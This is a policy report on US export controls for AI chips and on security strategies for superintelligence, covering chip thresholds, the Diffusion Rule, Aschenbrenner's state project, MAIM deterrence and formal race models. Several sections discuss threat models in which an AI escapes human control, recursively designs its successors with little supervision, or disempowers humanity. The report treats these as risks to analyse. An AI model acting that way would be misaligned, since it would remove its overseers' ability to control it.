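| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4% above |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 51% below |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3.3 times the threshold |

Dividing the limit of 4,800 by 16 gives 300, so a chip that performs 299 trillion 16-bit operations per second is under the limit. Nvidia can make such a chip by switching off some of the processing units in an existing one, instead of designing a new one.

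The 2022 rule was easier to avoid because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, on processing power and connection speed. Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, cut its connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 in the same way from the H100, which has the same processing speed as the H200. For about a year, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the threshold score.

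### The October 2023 rule

The revised rule closed this gap by dropping connection speed as a test, as the National Law Review explains. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so both the A800 and the H800 needed one. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau says in reply to a comment that it kept the connection speed test, but the revised thresholds don't include it.

With the test removed, only the score of each chip mattered, so a company could have avoided the controls by selling two smaller chips in place of one large one. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a threshold for performance density, which it said was "designed to preempt future workarounds". Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence if its TPP was at least 1,600.

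The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a silicon area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If it were split into two chips, each with half the processing power and half the area, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would be unchanged. To get under the density limit, a manufacturer has to spread the same processing power over more silicon, which is expensive. A Chinese company can still assemble a powerful system from permitted chips, but it pays for more silicon, electricity and connections between chips.

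A middle band also covered data centre chips just below the main limits, either with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Sellers had to notify the government before shipping these chips to China, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid even this requirement. A chip must perform fewer than 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second to stay below a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 performs 148 trillion. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. The H20 used a large and costly piece of silicon to deliver about 15% of the H200's processing power, but Nvidia could sell it in China without seeking permission.

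The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement for chips from China to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The 2022 restrictions had left Chinese companies free to buy chips through subsidiaries or middlemen outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security would approve sales to the added countries by default, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A companion rule tightened the restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

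Some of the 43 public comments on the first rule anticipated later arguments. One person warned that the controls had significantly helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. The Bureau accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill gaps in the market, and said that it had aimed the controls at goods China couldn't yet make. This is a reasonable way to choose targets, but each control becomes less useful as Chinese industry catches up, and gives that industry a reason to catch up faster.

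### Memory and the December 2024 rule

TPP and performance density measure how fast a chip can calculate, but not its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can fetch data from memory.

The speed at which a chip reads from memory matters most for inference, the running of a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The processor often finishes its calculations and waits for more data. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 29 times a second. The H20, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, can read it 57 times, and the H200, at 4,800, can read it 69 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate text about twice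 as fast as the A100, which Nvidia couldn't sell to China without a licence, and almost as fast as the H200.

This example makes the H20 look better than it is. A data centre serves many users at once and can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, so processing power matters more than it does for one user, and it matters even more in training. Still, a rule about calculation speed had left China with a very good chip for running models. According to Triolo, American officials recognised the H20's value for inference only after Nvidia had designed it to fit the 2023 limits. They did not require licences for it until April 2025.

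The Commerce Department's rule of 2 December 2024 restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI chips depend on and that sit close to the processor. Until then, Chinese designers such as Huawei could still buy HBM abroad, mainly from South Korean companies, and combine it with their own processors. The rule required a licence for HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every type in production at the time. The restriction did not apply to memory inside a finished AI processor, so China could still buy the H20, which came with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

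The rule also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. Earlier chipmaking controls had mostly restricted what Chinese factories could buy to make chips; the new listings also made it harder for Chinese companies to build the tools themselves. New foreign direct product rules covered some equipment made outside the United States, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had their own controls.

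### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024 the largest remaining gaps in the controls were outside China. Smugglers could buy chips in a country with loose rules and ship them to China, and Chinese companies could remotely use chips in foreign data centres. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, announced on 13 January 2025, was meant to control where large numbers of advanced chips could go. It divided countries into three groups, usually called tiers.

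| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the UAE | National caps, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and also Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

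The standard cap for a tier 2 country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled roughly 50,000 of these chips. A country whose government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could double its allowance. Small orders, up to about 1,700 such chips a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap.

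Companies could also go beyond the national caps by meeting security and reporting standards. A company from a tier 1 country could get a general approval to build data centres abroad if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in tier 1 countries and put no more than 7% in any single tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from a tier 2 country could get approval for one country at a time, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027.

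The rule combined the strategies of control, diffusion and leverage that Winter-Levy had found in the Washington debate. It concentrated the largest clusters among allies, let American cloud companies expand abroad, and offered more chips to governments that accepted conditions. It also put into law the "trustometer" that one of his industry sources had imagined. The tiers divided the European Union's single market, with Germany and Spain in tier 1 and Poland and Portugal in tier 2. A government that had never helped China obtain chips could reasonably object to having a quota.

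The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from tier 1 countries. The rule exempted models whose weights had been published by their developers. It also exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, because controlling a model weaker than one anyone could download would achieve little. The threshold would have risen as open models improved.

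Weights are much easier to smuggle than chips, so the rule required the companies that held weights to protect them. There was little chance to see whether the caps or the controls on weights worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

### Two reasons for the same controls

The national security coalition's case for the controls appears in the rules themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Chinese uses of advanced computing in military planning, radar jamming, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. One commenter replied that China's weapons mostly run on older chips that it makes itself. The bureau conceded that some weapons do, but said the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers that help to design them, need better chips. Someone who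 accepts this case would want the controls to last as long as the rivalry does, and would see any narrowing of the gap between the two countries as a loss.

Many people in the governance-focused coalition want an American lead because it gives developers time for safety work. Suppose an American laboratory is 18 months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and finds that its newest model needs six more months of testing and repair. It can do the work and still be a year ahead. With a two-month lead, it would have to choose between doing the work and staying ahead. But the chip rules don't require the laboratory to do this work, and they wouldn't stop it from using all 18 months to build something more dangerous, as it might.

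They also want fewer competitors at the frontier, arguing that a few developers can watch each other and reach agreements more easily than many can. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that chips suit this purpose even better than nuclear materials do. Each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield expected the largest training runs to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, which would leave very few organisations to regulate.

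A third governance aim is to use access to chips to get countries to regulate AI training. In Belfield's proposal, each country would regulate its own large training runs, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the best chips. To enforce this, governments would give every advanced chip an identity number, track its owners and carry out random audits. An auditor could also send a coded challenge to chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run, and the auditor could detect this possibility without seeing the computation itself.

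Under this plan, China could regain access to advanced chips by accepting the rules, an option it did not have under the controls of 2022 to 2024. Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge, visible concentrations of chips. Better algorithms, or methods for training a model across many scattered sites, would weaken it.

The controls are useful for bargaining only while China needs foreign chips, and a long ban encourages China to stop needing them. Chinese officials would also have to believe that the United States would lift the ban in return for good behaviour, which is hard if American leaders keep describing their goal as the largest possible lead. People who want a permanent lead have no reason to trade the controls away, but anyone who wants to exchange them for an agreement has reason to do so fairly soon.

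Supporters with these different motives can agree on whether to sell China an advanced chip, but other decisions would divide them. If a leading American laboratory proposed to stop training for six months to fix a safety problem, a governance actor would say that the lead exists to allow such pauses, while a security actor would worry about losing a third of it. If China offered to open its data centres to inspectors in return for chips, many governance actors would want to negotiate, but most security actors would see a rival asking for better weapons. The two groups would probably also disagree about whether to sell 100,000 chips to a close ally with no rules on AI safety.

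Registration and audits would make a good test, because hawks have their own reason to like them. A chip that reports its location is harder to smuggle. But Belfield's scheme would also cover American data centres and let inspectors look for unreported training runs by American companies. Hawks who support tracking chips in countries such as Malaysia might well oppose it in the United States.

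## Superintelligence enters security planning, June 2024 to March 2025

The Biden administration's chip controls did not depend on any particular forecast of how capable AI would become. Starting in June 2024, some security writers planned for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and for superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all of it. They argued that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower every other country. But they disagreed about whether the United States should build it first or stop anyone from building it.

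### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his memo, "Situational Awareness", on 4 June 2024. It runs to 165 pages. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April, in his account for seeking outside comments on a safety document, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the memo. He therefore had money riding on the future he described. His argument goes as follows:

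1. AI could match human AI researchers by about 2027.
2. A laboratory could then run a hundred million copies of it to automate AI research, make a decade's progress in a year, and reach superintelligence by about 2030.
3. Superintelligence would speed up weapons research too, and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
4. A lead of a year or two, perhaps even months, would decide any war.
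5. China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing American methods.
6. No private company can protect or control such a technology, so the government will take charge of it.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The claim about war also has problems. Aschenbrenner supports it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could open a gap this wide within a few years, and that the side ahead could defeat even nuclear weapons, using better sensors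 to find hidden submarines and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

In 1991, however, the coalition's lead was in weapons it had already built and its crews had trained with. A country that designs a better interceptor in a week must still manufacture and test it. Aschenbrenner admits that such obstacles could slow progress, but thinks a billion superintelligent scientists could still achieve a great deal.

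He took China more seriously than many people in Washington did. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He supported the chip controls but thought they were not enough on their own. He estimated that the controls might triple the cost of computing power for Chinese laboratories, while stolen research methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

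In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he proposes a government AGI effort by 2027 or 2028 as a remedy. He expects the leading laboratories and cloud companies to merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government, on terms like those between the Defense Department and Boeing, rather than be literally nationalised. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and the Senate might confirm the officials in charge. Civilian uses would return to private companies once the danger had passed.

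Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also argues that the project would be better than the alternatives. Democracies put their armies under elected governments, and he doesn't want a chief executive to control what he considers the most powerful weapon ever made. He thinks licensing and safety standards are too slow for a year in which the facts change every week. Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous safety tests, just as spies report that China has stolen the model. He is confident that a government would decide better than start-ups, but not that it would decide well.

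The project would pool the resources of a close group of democracies, as Britain and the United States did for nuclear weapons in the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Washington would offer China a deal only once China had clearly lost. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a discouraging precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union turned the offer down, and one of the studies the paper reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could see Aschenbrenner's offer the same way.

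### Securing the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's project would achieve little if China could steal the result. A thief can copy a model's weights like any other file, and the methods used to build the model are also worth stealing. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he says leaked methods are the most likely way for China to stay competitive, because the laboratories were developing the techniques for AGI years before they would have AGI weights to protect.

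He cites Google DeepMind, which he thinks may have had the best security of any laboratory. Its safety framework listed security levels from 0 to 4, where level 4 might give some chance of stopping the most capable states. He says the company admitted to being at level 0. Reaching level 4 would take data centres with no connection to outside networks, research in rooms built for classified work, intense vetting of staff, and approval from several people to run any code. He quotes an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights from a private company that tried all this alone.

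Laboratories resist such measures because they slow research. Aschenbrenner replies that the whole country benefits from the slowdown each company bears. He argues that if every American laboratory worked 10% more slowly but kept its secrets, the United States would keep 90% of its rate of progress as an advantage over China, whereas it would have no advantage if the laboratories worked at full speed and China copied everything. This is a sound argument for common rules, though he overstates the difference, since China would need time to use what it stole.

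Secrecy on this scale may not be possible. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at each laboratory need to know the key details of a given advance, but RAND researchers found methods far harder to contain than weights, because methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also reports Toby Ord's study of the original Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated. Ord concluded that even security like that at Los Alamos would leave rivals close behind and very little time for safety work at the end. If he is right, the project could not count on the comfortable lead that is supposed to make it safe.

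Good security could also make the race worse. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, an informal forum post, points out that protecting the weights makes winning more valuable, because a winner whose model is easy to steal won't stay ahead for long. The post offers this only as a possible effect, and it does not outweigh the case for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

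### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, officially endorsed the idea of a state project in its annual report of 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every area of thought and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

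Despite its name, the proposal was closer to a large procurement programme than to the secret wartime organisation that built the atomic bomb. The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. It set no budget and did not propose merging the laboratories.

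Existing law might have allowed a president to go much further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the Defense Production Act allows the government to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of essential materials. A president who used the act to take most of the country's advanced chips could in effect ban large training runs outside a government project without nationalising any laboratories.

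The Commission's evidence that China was running such a race was weak. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist critical of the AI race, called it "threadbare". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written two years later, still found that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Commission could reasonably reply that waiting for proof would mean starting too late, although that argument would justify a programme whatever China was doing.

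*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which looks at how to run such an effort, notes that many data centre components come from supply chains that China could use for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. A government in a hurry would therefore have to either build its most sensitive facility partly from equipment it didn't trust, or wait and lose some of the lead the project was meant to secure.

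By February 2025, when Axios interviewed two of the commissioners for *US China Commission Pushes Race to AGI* (2025), there was broad support in Washington for competing with China but little for regulating AI companies. The Commission's plan fit these preferences because it offered companies contracts without imposing safety rules.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, starts from much the same forecast but rejects a Manhattan Project for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, its authors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Hendrycks belongs to the governance-focused coalition and Schmidt to the national security one. They could write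 a strategy together because both saw a sole winner of the race, whether China or an AI that had escaped human control, as a threat to national survival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for AI wrongly assumes China would not intervene. If China did nothing, its leaders would have to accept either permanent American dominance or the risk that the United States lost control of the AI. A data centre large enough for the project would be easy to find and hard to protect. According to the paper, China would be more likely to attack it than to accept defeat, and the United States would do the same if the positions were reversed.

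"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that rival states already have, or soon will have, a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence must expect others to wreck its project. It describes a ladder of responses that rises from espionage and covert sabotage of a training run to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally to physical attacks. It recommends that states explain this ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war, and that they build large data centres far from cities.

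The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens. This makes it more like Israeli and American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

The strategy's other two parts are more conventional, and a supporter of the October 2022 chip controls could accept both without holding any view about superintelligence. Non-proliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors" by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and putting safeguards on the models themselves. Competitiveness means making chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply, and using AI widely in the economy and the armed forces.

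### Whether the threat would work

For MAIM to deter anyone, states would have to see what a rival was doing, have some shared idea of what would provoke each other, and act before it was too late. Critics doubted each of these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), six months after the strategy appeared.

The hardest problem is for states to see how far their rivals have got. Critics at RAND warned that a state with poor information might attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden advance could catch it unaware. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide, and that most laboratories are so insecure that capable states can spy on them. They accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. MAIM would at least give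 states a reason to agree to inspections.

A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. Spies would have to get that information from inside the laboratory, so the spying that would make MAIM stable depends on the weak security that Aschenbrenner wanted to fix. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends fixing it, to stop terrorists. A laboratory might be able to keep criminals out while letting Chinese intelligence in, but this would be difficult to arrange. Inspections by agreement would be better, if both governments would accept them.

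The paper's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with very little human supervision. This line is more definite than "AGI", but automation tends to come gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says the early stages may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents to build AI. If AI does 60% of a laboratory's research one year and 90% the next, a rival has no obvious moment at which to act, and the laboratory can always say that people are still in charge.

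Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the US power grid. Courts also enforce vague standards such as "reasonable". These examples show that a threat can have a vague threshold, but both sides can see a blackout. Clearer warnings about the response won't help much if two governments can't tell whether the forbidden event has happened.

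David Abecassis objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if those projections proved too optimistic. A government that needed two months to confirm a report and another month to prepare an attack could act before a year-long recursion finished, but not before a three-week one did. But a slower recursion also gives a rival more time to catch up, which makes the first state's lead less decisive and sabotage less necessary.

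Even a credible threat might not stop a determined state. The RAND critics pointed out that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A government that thought it had, say, a 30% chance of finishing undetected might as well try if it would lose only the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow it down, because it would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less alarming research methods. If it refused to talk, other states would know its intentions. On this account, MAIM would make a bid for dominance slower and costlier and might persuade most states not to try, which is a weaker claim than deterrence usually implies.

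Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if a project became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a rival could threaten it only with missiles, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Under the MAIM proposal, states should avoid such hardening. But a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to harden its data centres, and the security dilemma implies that its rival would see this as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

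### A model of the race

All these proposals assume that a close race makes developers less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. The model has four variables:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill and resources, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
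- **Safety (s)** is the care a team chooses to take, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster if the team wins.
- **Range of capability (μ)** shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a careless team can beat a much better one.
- **Enmity (e)** shows how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

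The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither team can do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know nothing about their own capability or each other's, and suppose both choose the same safety level, s. Each wins half the time. If one team raises its safety by a small amount, d, two things happen:

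- Half the time it wins anyway, and its AI is safer by d. It gains d/2.
- Its chance of winning falls by d/μ. Each win it loses would have been worth s and is now worth s(1 − e), a difference of es. It loses des/μ.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so 1/2 = es/μ, which gives:

s = μ/(2e), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

Neither team gains from a larger change either. For example, if μ and e are both 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. A team that drops to 0.4 wins 59.5% of the time but scores 0.238 on average (0.595 × 0.4), compared with 0.25 if it stays at 0.5. A team that rises to 0.6 averages 0.243.

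| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

With μ and e at 1, two fully careful teams would each score 0.5, twice what they get at equilibrium. But if one cut its safety to 0.9, it would win 59.5% of the time and score 0.536, so neither can trust the other to stay careful. More competitors make this worse, because with n teams the formula becomes μ/(ne), and five teams with the same values would choose a safety level of only 0.2. This supports the governance coalition's wish for fewer developers at the frontier.

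The table also shows that the danger depends heavily on enmity, e. Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival is at stake amounts to setting e close to 1. A government that expected to live tolerably well with a Chinese victory would have a lower e and take more care. Describing a race as all-or-nothing could therefore make it more dangerous, even if nobody's capabilities changed. But this is a simple model with no regulators, spies or sabotage, in which each team chooses its safety level only once. Nobody has measured μ or e for real laboratories.

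### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e) in equilibrium, where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. A stronger team can be more careful, but a weaker one knows it is probably behind and takes more risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level of up to the gap between them divided by e before the follower has reason to overtake it by lowering its own safety level.

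The chances of disaster below are averaged over all possible capabilities, with μ set at 1. The last row assumes the leader is as careful as it can be without losing its lead.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when no team knows its own strength or the others'. But once each team knows its own strength, sharing that knowledge doesn't raise the risk when enmity is 1, and lowers it when enmity is 0.5.

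Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager explored this further in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), using a model in which better performance raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They found that teams compete less hard and can take more care when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. In the simpler model, with e at 1, a known gap of 0.9 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.9, while a gap of 0.1 allows only 0.1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

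This is awkward for MAIM, which calls for rivals to see each other's projects. If the United States and China learned that they were almost level, both might speed up. One possible reply is that states under MAIM can respond by sabotaging or inspecting a project, while teams in the race models can respond only by taking less care. If so, transparency would help when it came with a way to stop a dangerous project, and might do harm without one.

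Safety research can have a similarly mixed effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which better safety technology can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. In the same model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

### Whether the winner takes all

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what would happen if someone built superintelligence. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to build it would control it and gain a decisive advantage. Under the extinction doctrine, progress would be equally fast, but people would lose control of the result, probably leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will do much of the work that people now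 do, but won't produce weapons that let one country defeat all others. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these doctrines. Aschenbrenner, for example, argues for dominance but worries a good deal about control.

The dominance doctrine depends on a small lead growing into a permanent one. Amadori and colleagues explain the reasoning: once AI does the research, better AI speeds it up, so the gap keeps widening. Whether a rival can catch up depends on how much the research speeds up. Suppose two laboratories automate their research four months apart, and each then doubles its capability every two months. The leader will always be four times as capable, but its rival will reach every level four months later. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two months, then one, then half a month. The leader passes through every doubling in four months,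 by the time its rival begins. Real progress would hit limits, such as the time it takes to build chips or run experiments. For a lead to be decisive, something like the second pattern must last long enough, and the leader must then have factories and armies that can turn ideas into weapons.

There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers it cites think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Jeffrey Ding's history of earlier technologies also supports this doubt, because it finds that wide adoption mattered more than invention. A decisive advantage is still possible, since no earlier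 technology could do its own research, but a large public programme shouldn't treat one as certain.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that a race to build it would therefore defeat its own purpose. They argue that racing would give China a reason to attack and make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and that an American victory could concentrate enough power in a few hands to undermine democracy at home. Aschenbrenner answers this last concern by arguing that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military before. But he also expects robots to replace many soldiers and police, and warns that a dictator could program them for perfect obedience.

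Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does best by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country's payoff in a trust dilemma is 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. It should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and inspections could raise its confidence above that level.

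A person who expects to keep control of superintelligence might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, which would make racing always the better choice. Aschenbrenner also thinks a treaty would fail because either side could break out too easily. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone could control the technology and partly about whether inspectors could catch cheating in time, and calling the situation a trust dilemma settles neither question.

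Much of what the three proposals recommend would make sense even if nobody could win outright. Better laboratory security is worthwhile because stolen models could help terrorists or ordinary Chinese companies. Making more chips at home is worthwhile too. A modest research programme like the one the National Security Commission on AI proposed in 2021 can also be justified without believing in superintelligence. A crash project costing trillions of dollars is harder to justify without that belief, because only a decisive and lasting advantage would be worth the expense and the danger of provoking China.

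The case for attacking a rival's data centre also depends on the AI race being winner-take-all, since few governments would risk war to prevent a gradual economic disadvantage. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. If Beijing believed that an American laboratory was about to gain permanent control over China, it might attack even if it was wrong.

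## The split over selling chips to China, 2025 to January 2026

At the start of 2025, few influential people in Washington argued openly for selling China better AI chips. No major technology company suggested it when the new Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy that March, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay sceptical of export controls. Ten months later, the Commerce Department was ready to consider sales to China of a chip with more than three times the processing power that requires a licence.

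### Two lessons from DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. It was roughly competitive with OpenAI's models and much cheaper to run. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value afterward.

Critics of the chip controls took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that the controls had failed. As Phenomenal World presents their argument, if DeepSeek had managed without restricted American chips, then China didn't need them, and if it had obtained them anyway, the ban wasn't working. The House China committee, however, concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, and took this as a reason for the United States to enforce its rules better and ban more chips.

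The dilemma leaves out chips that were legal to buy, such as Nvidia's H20. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote in a July 2025 letter that the H20 had directly enabled R1 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). If he was right, R1 showed that officials had set the limits in the wrong place, not that limits could never work.

### The H20 ban and the end of the Diffusion Rule

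The administration sided with the hawks at first. On 9 April it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a research group that said Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had very likely already broken a separate rule against using American chips in large supercomputers. Moolenaar later said that rule applied to supercomputers with about 4,550 or more H20s.

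In May the administration abandoned the Biden-era Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* points out that the decision also ended the rule's controls on model weights before they took effect.

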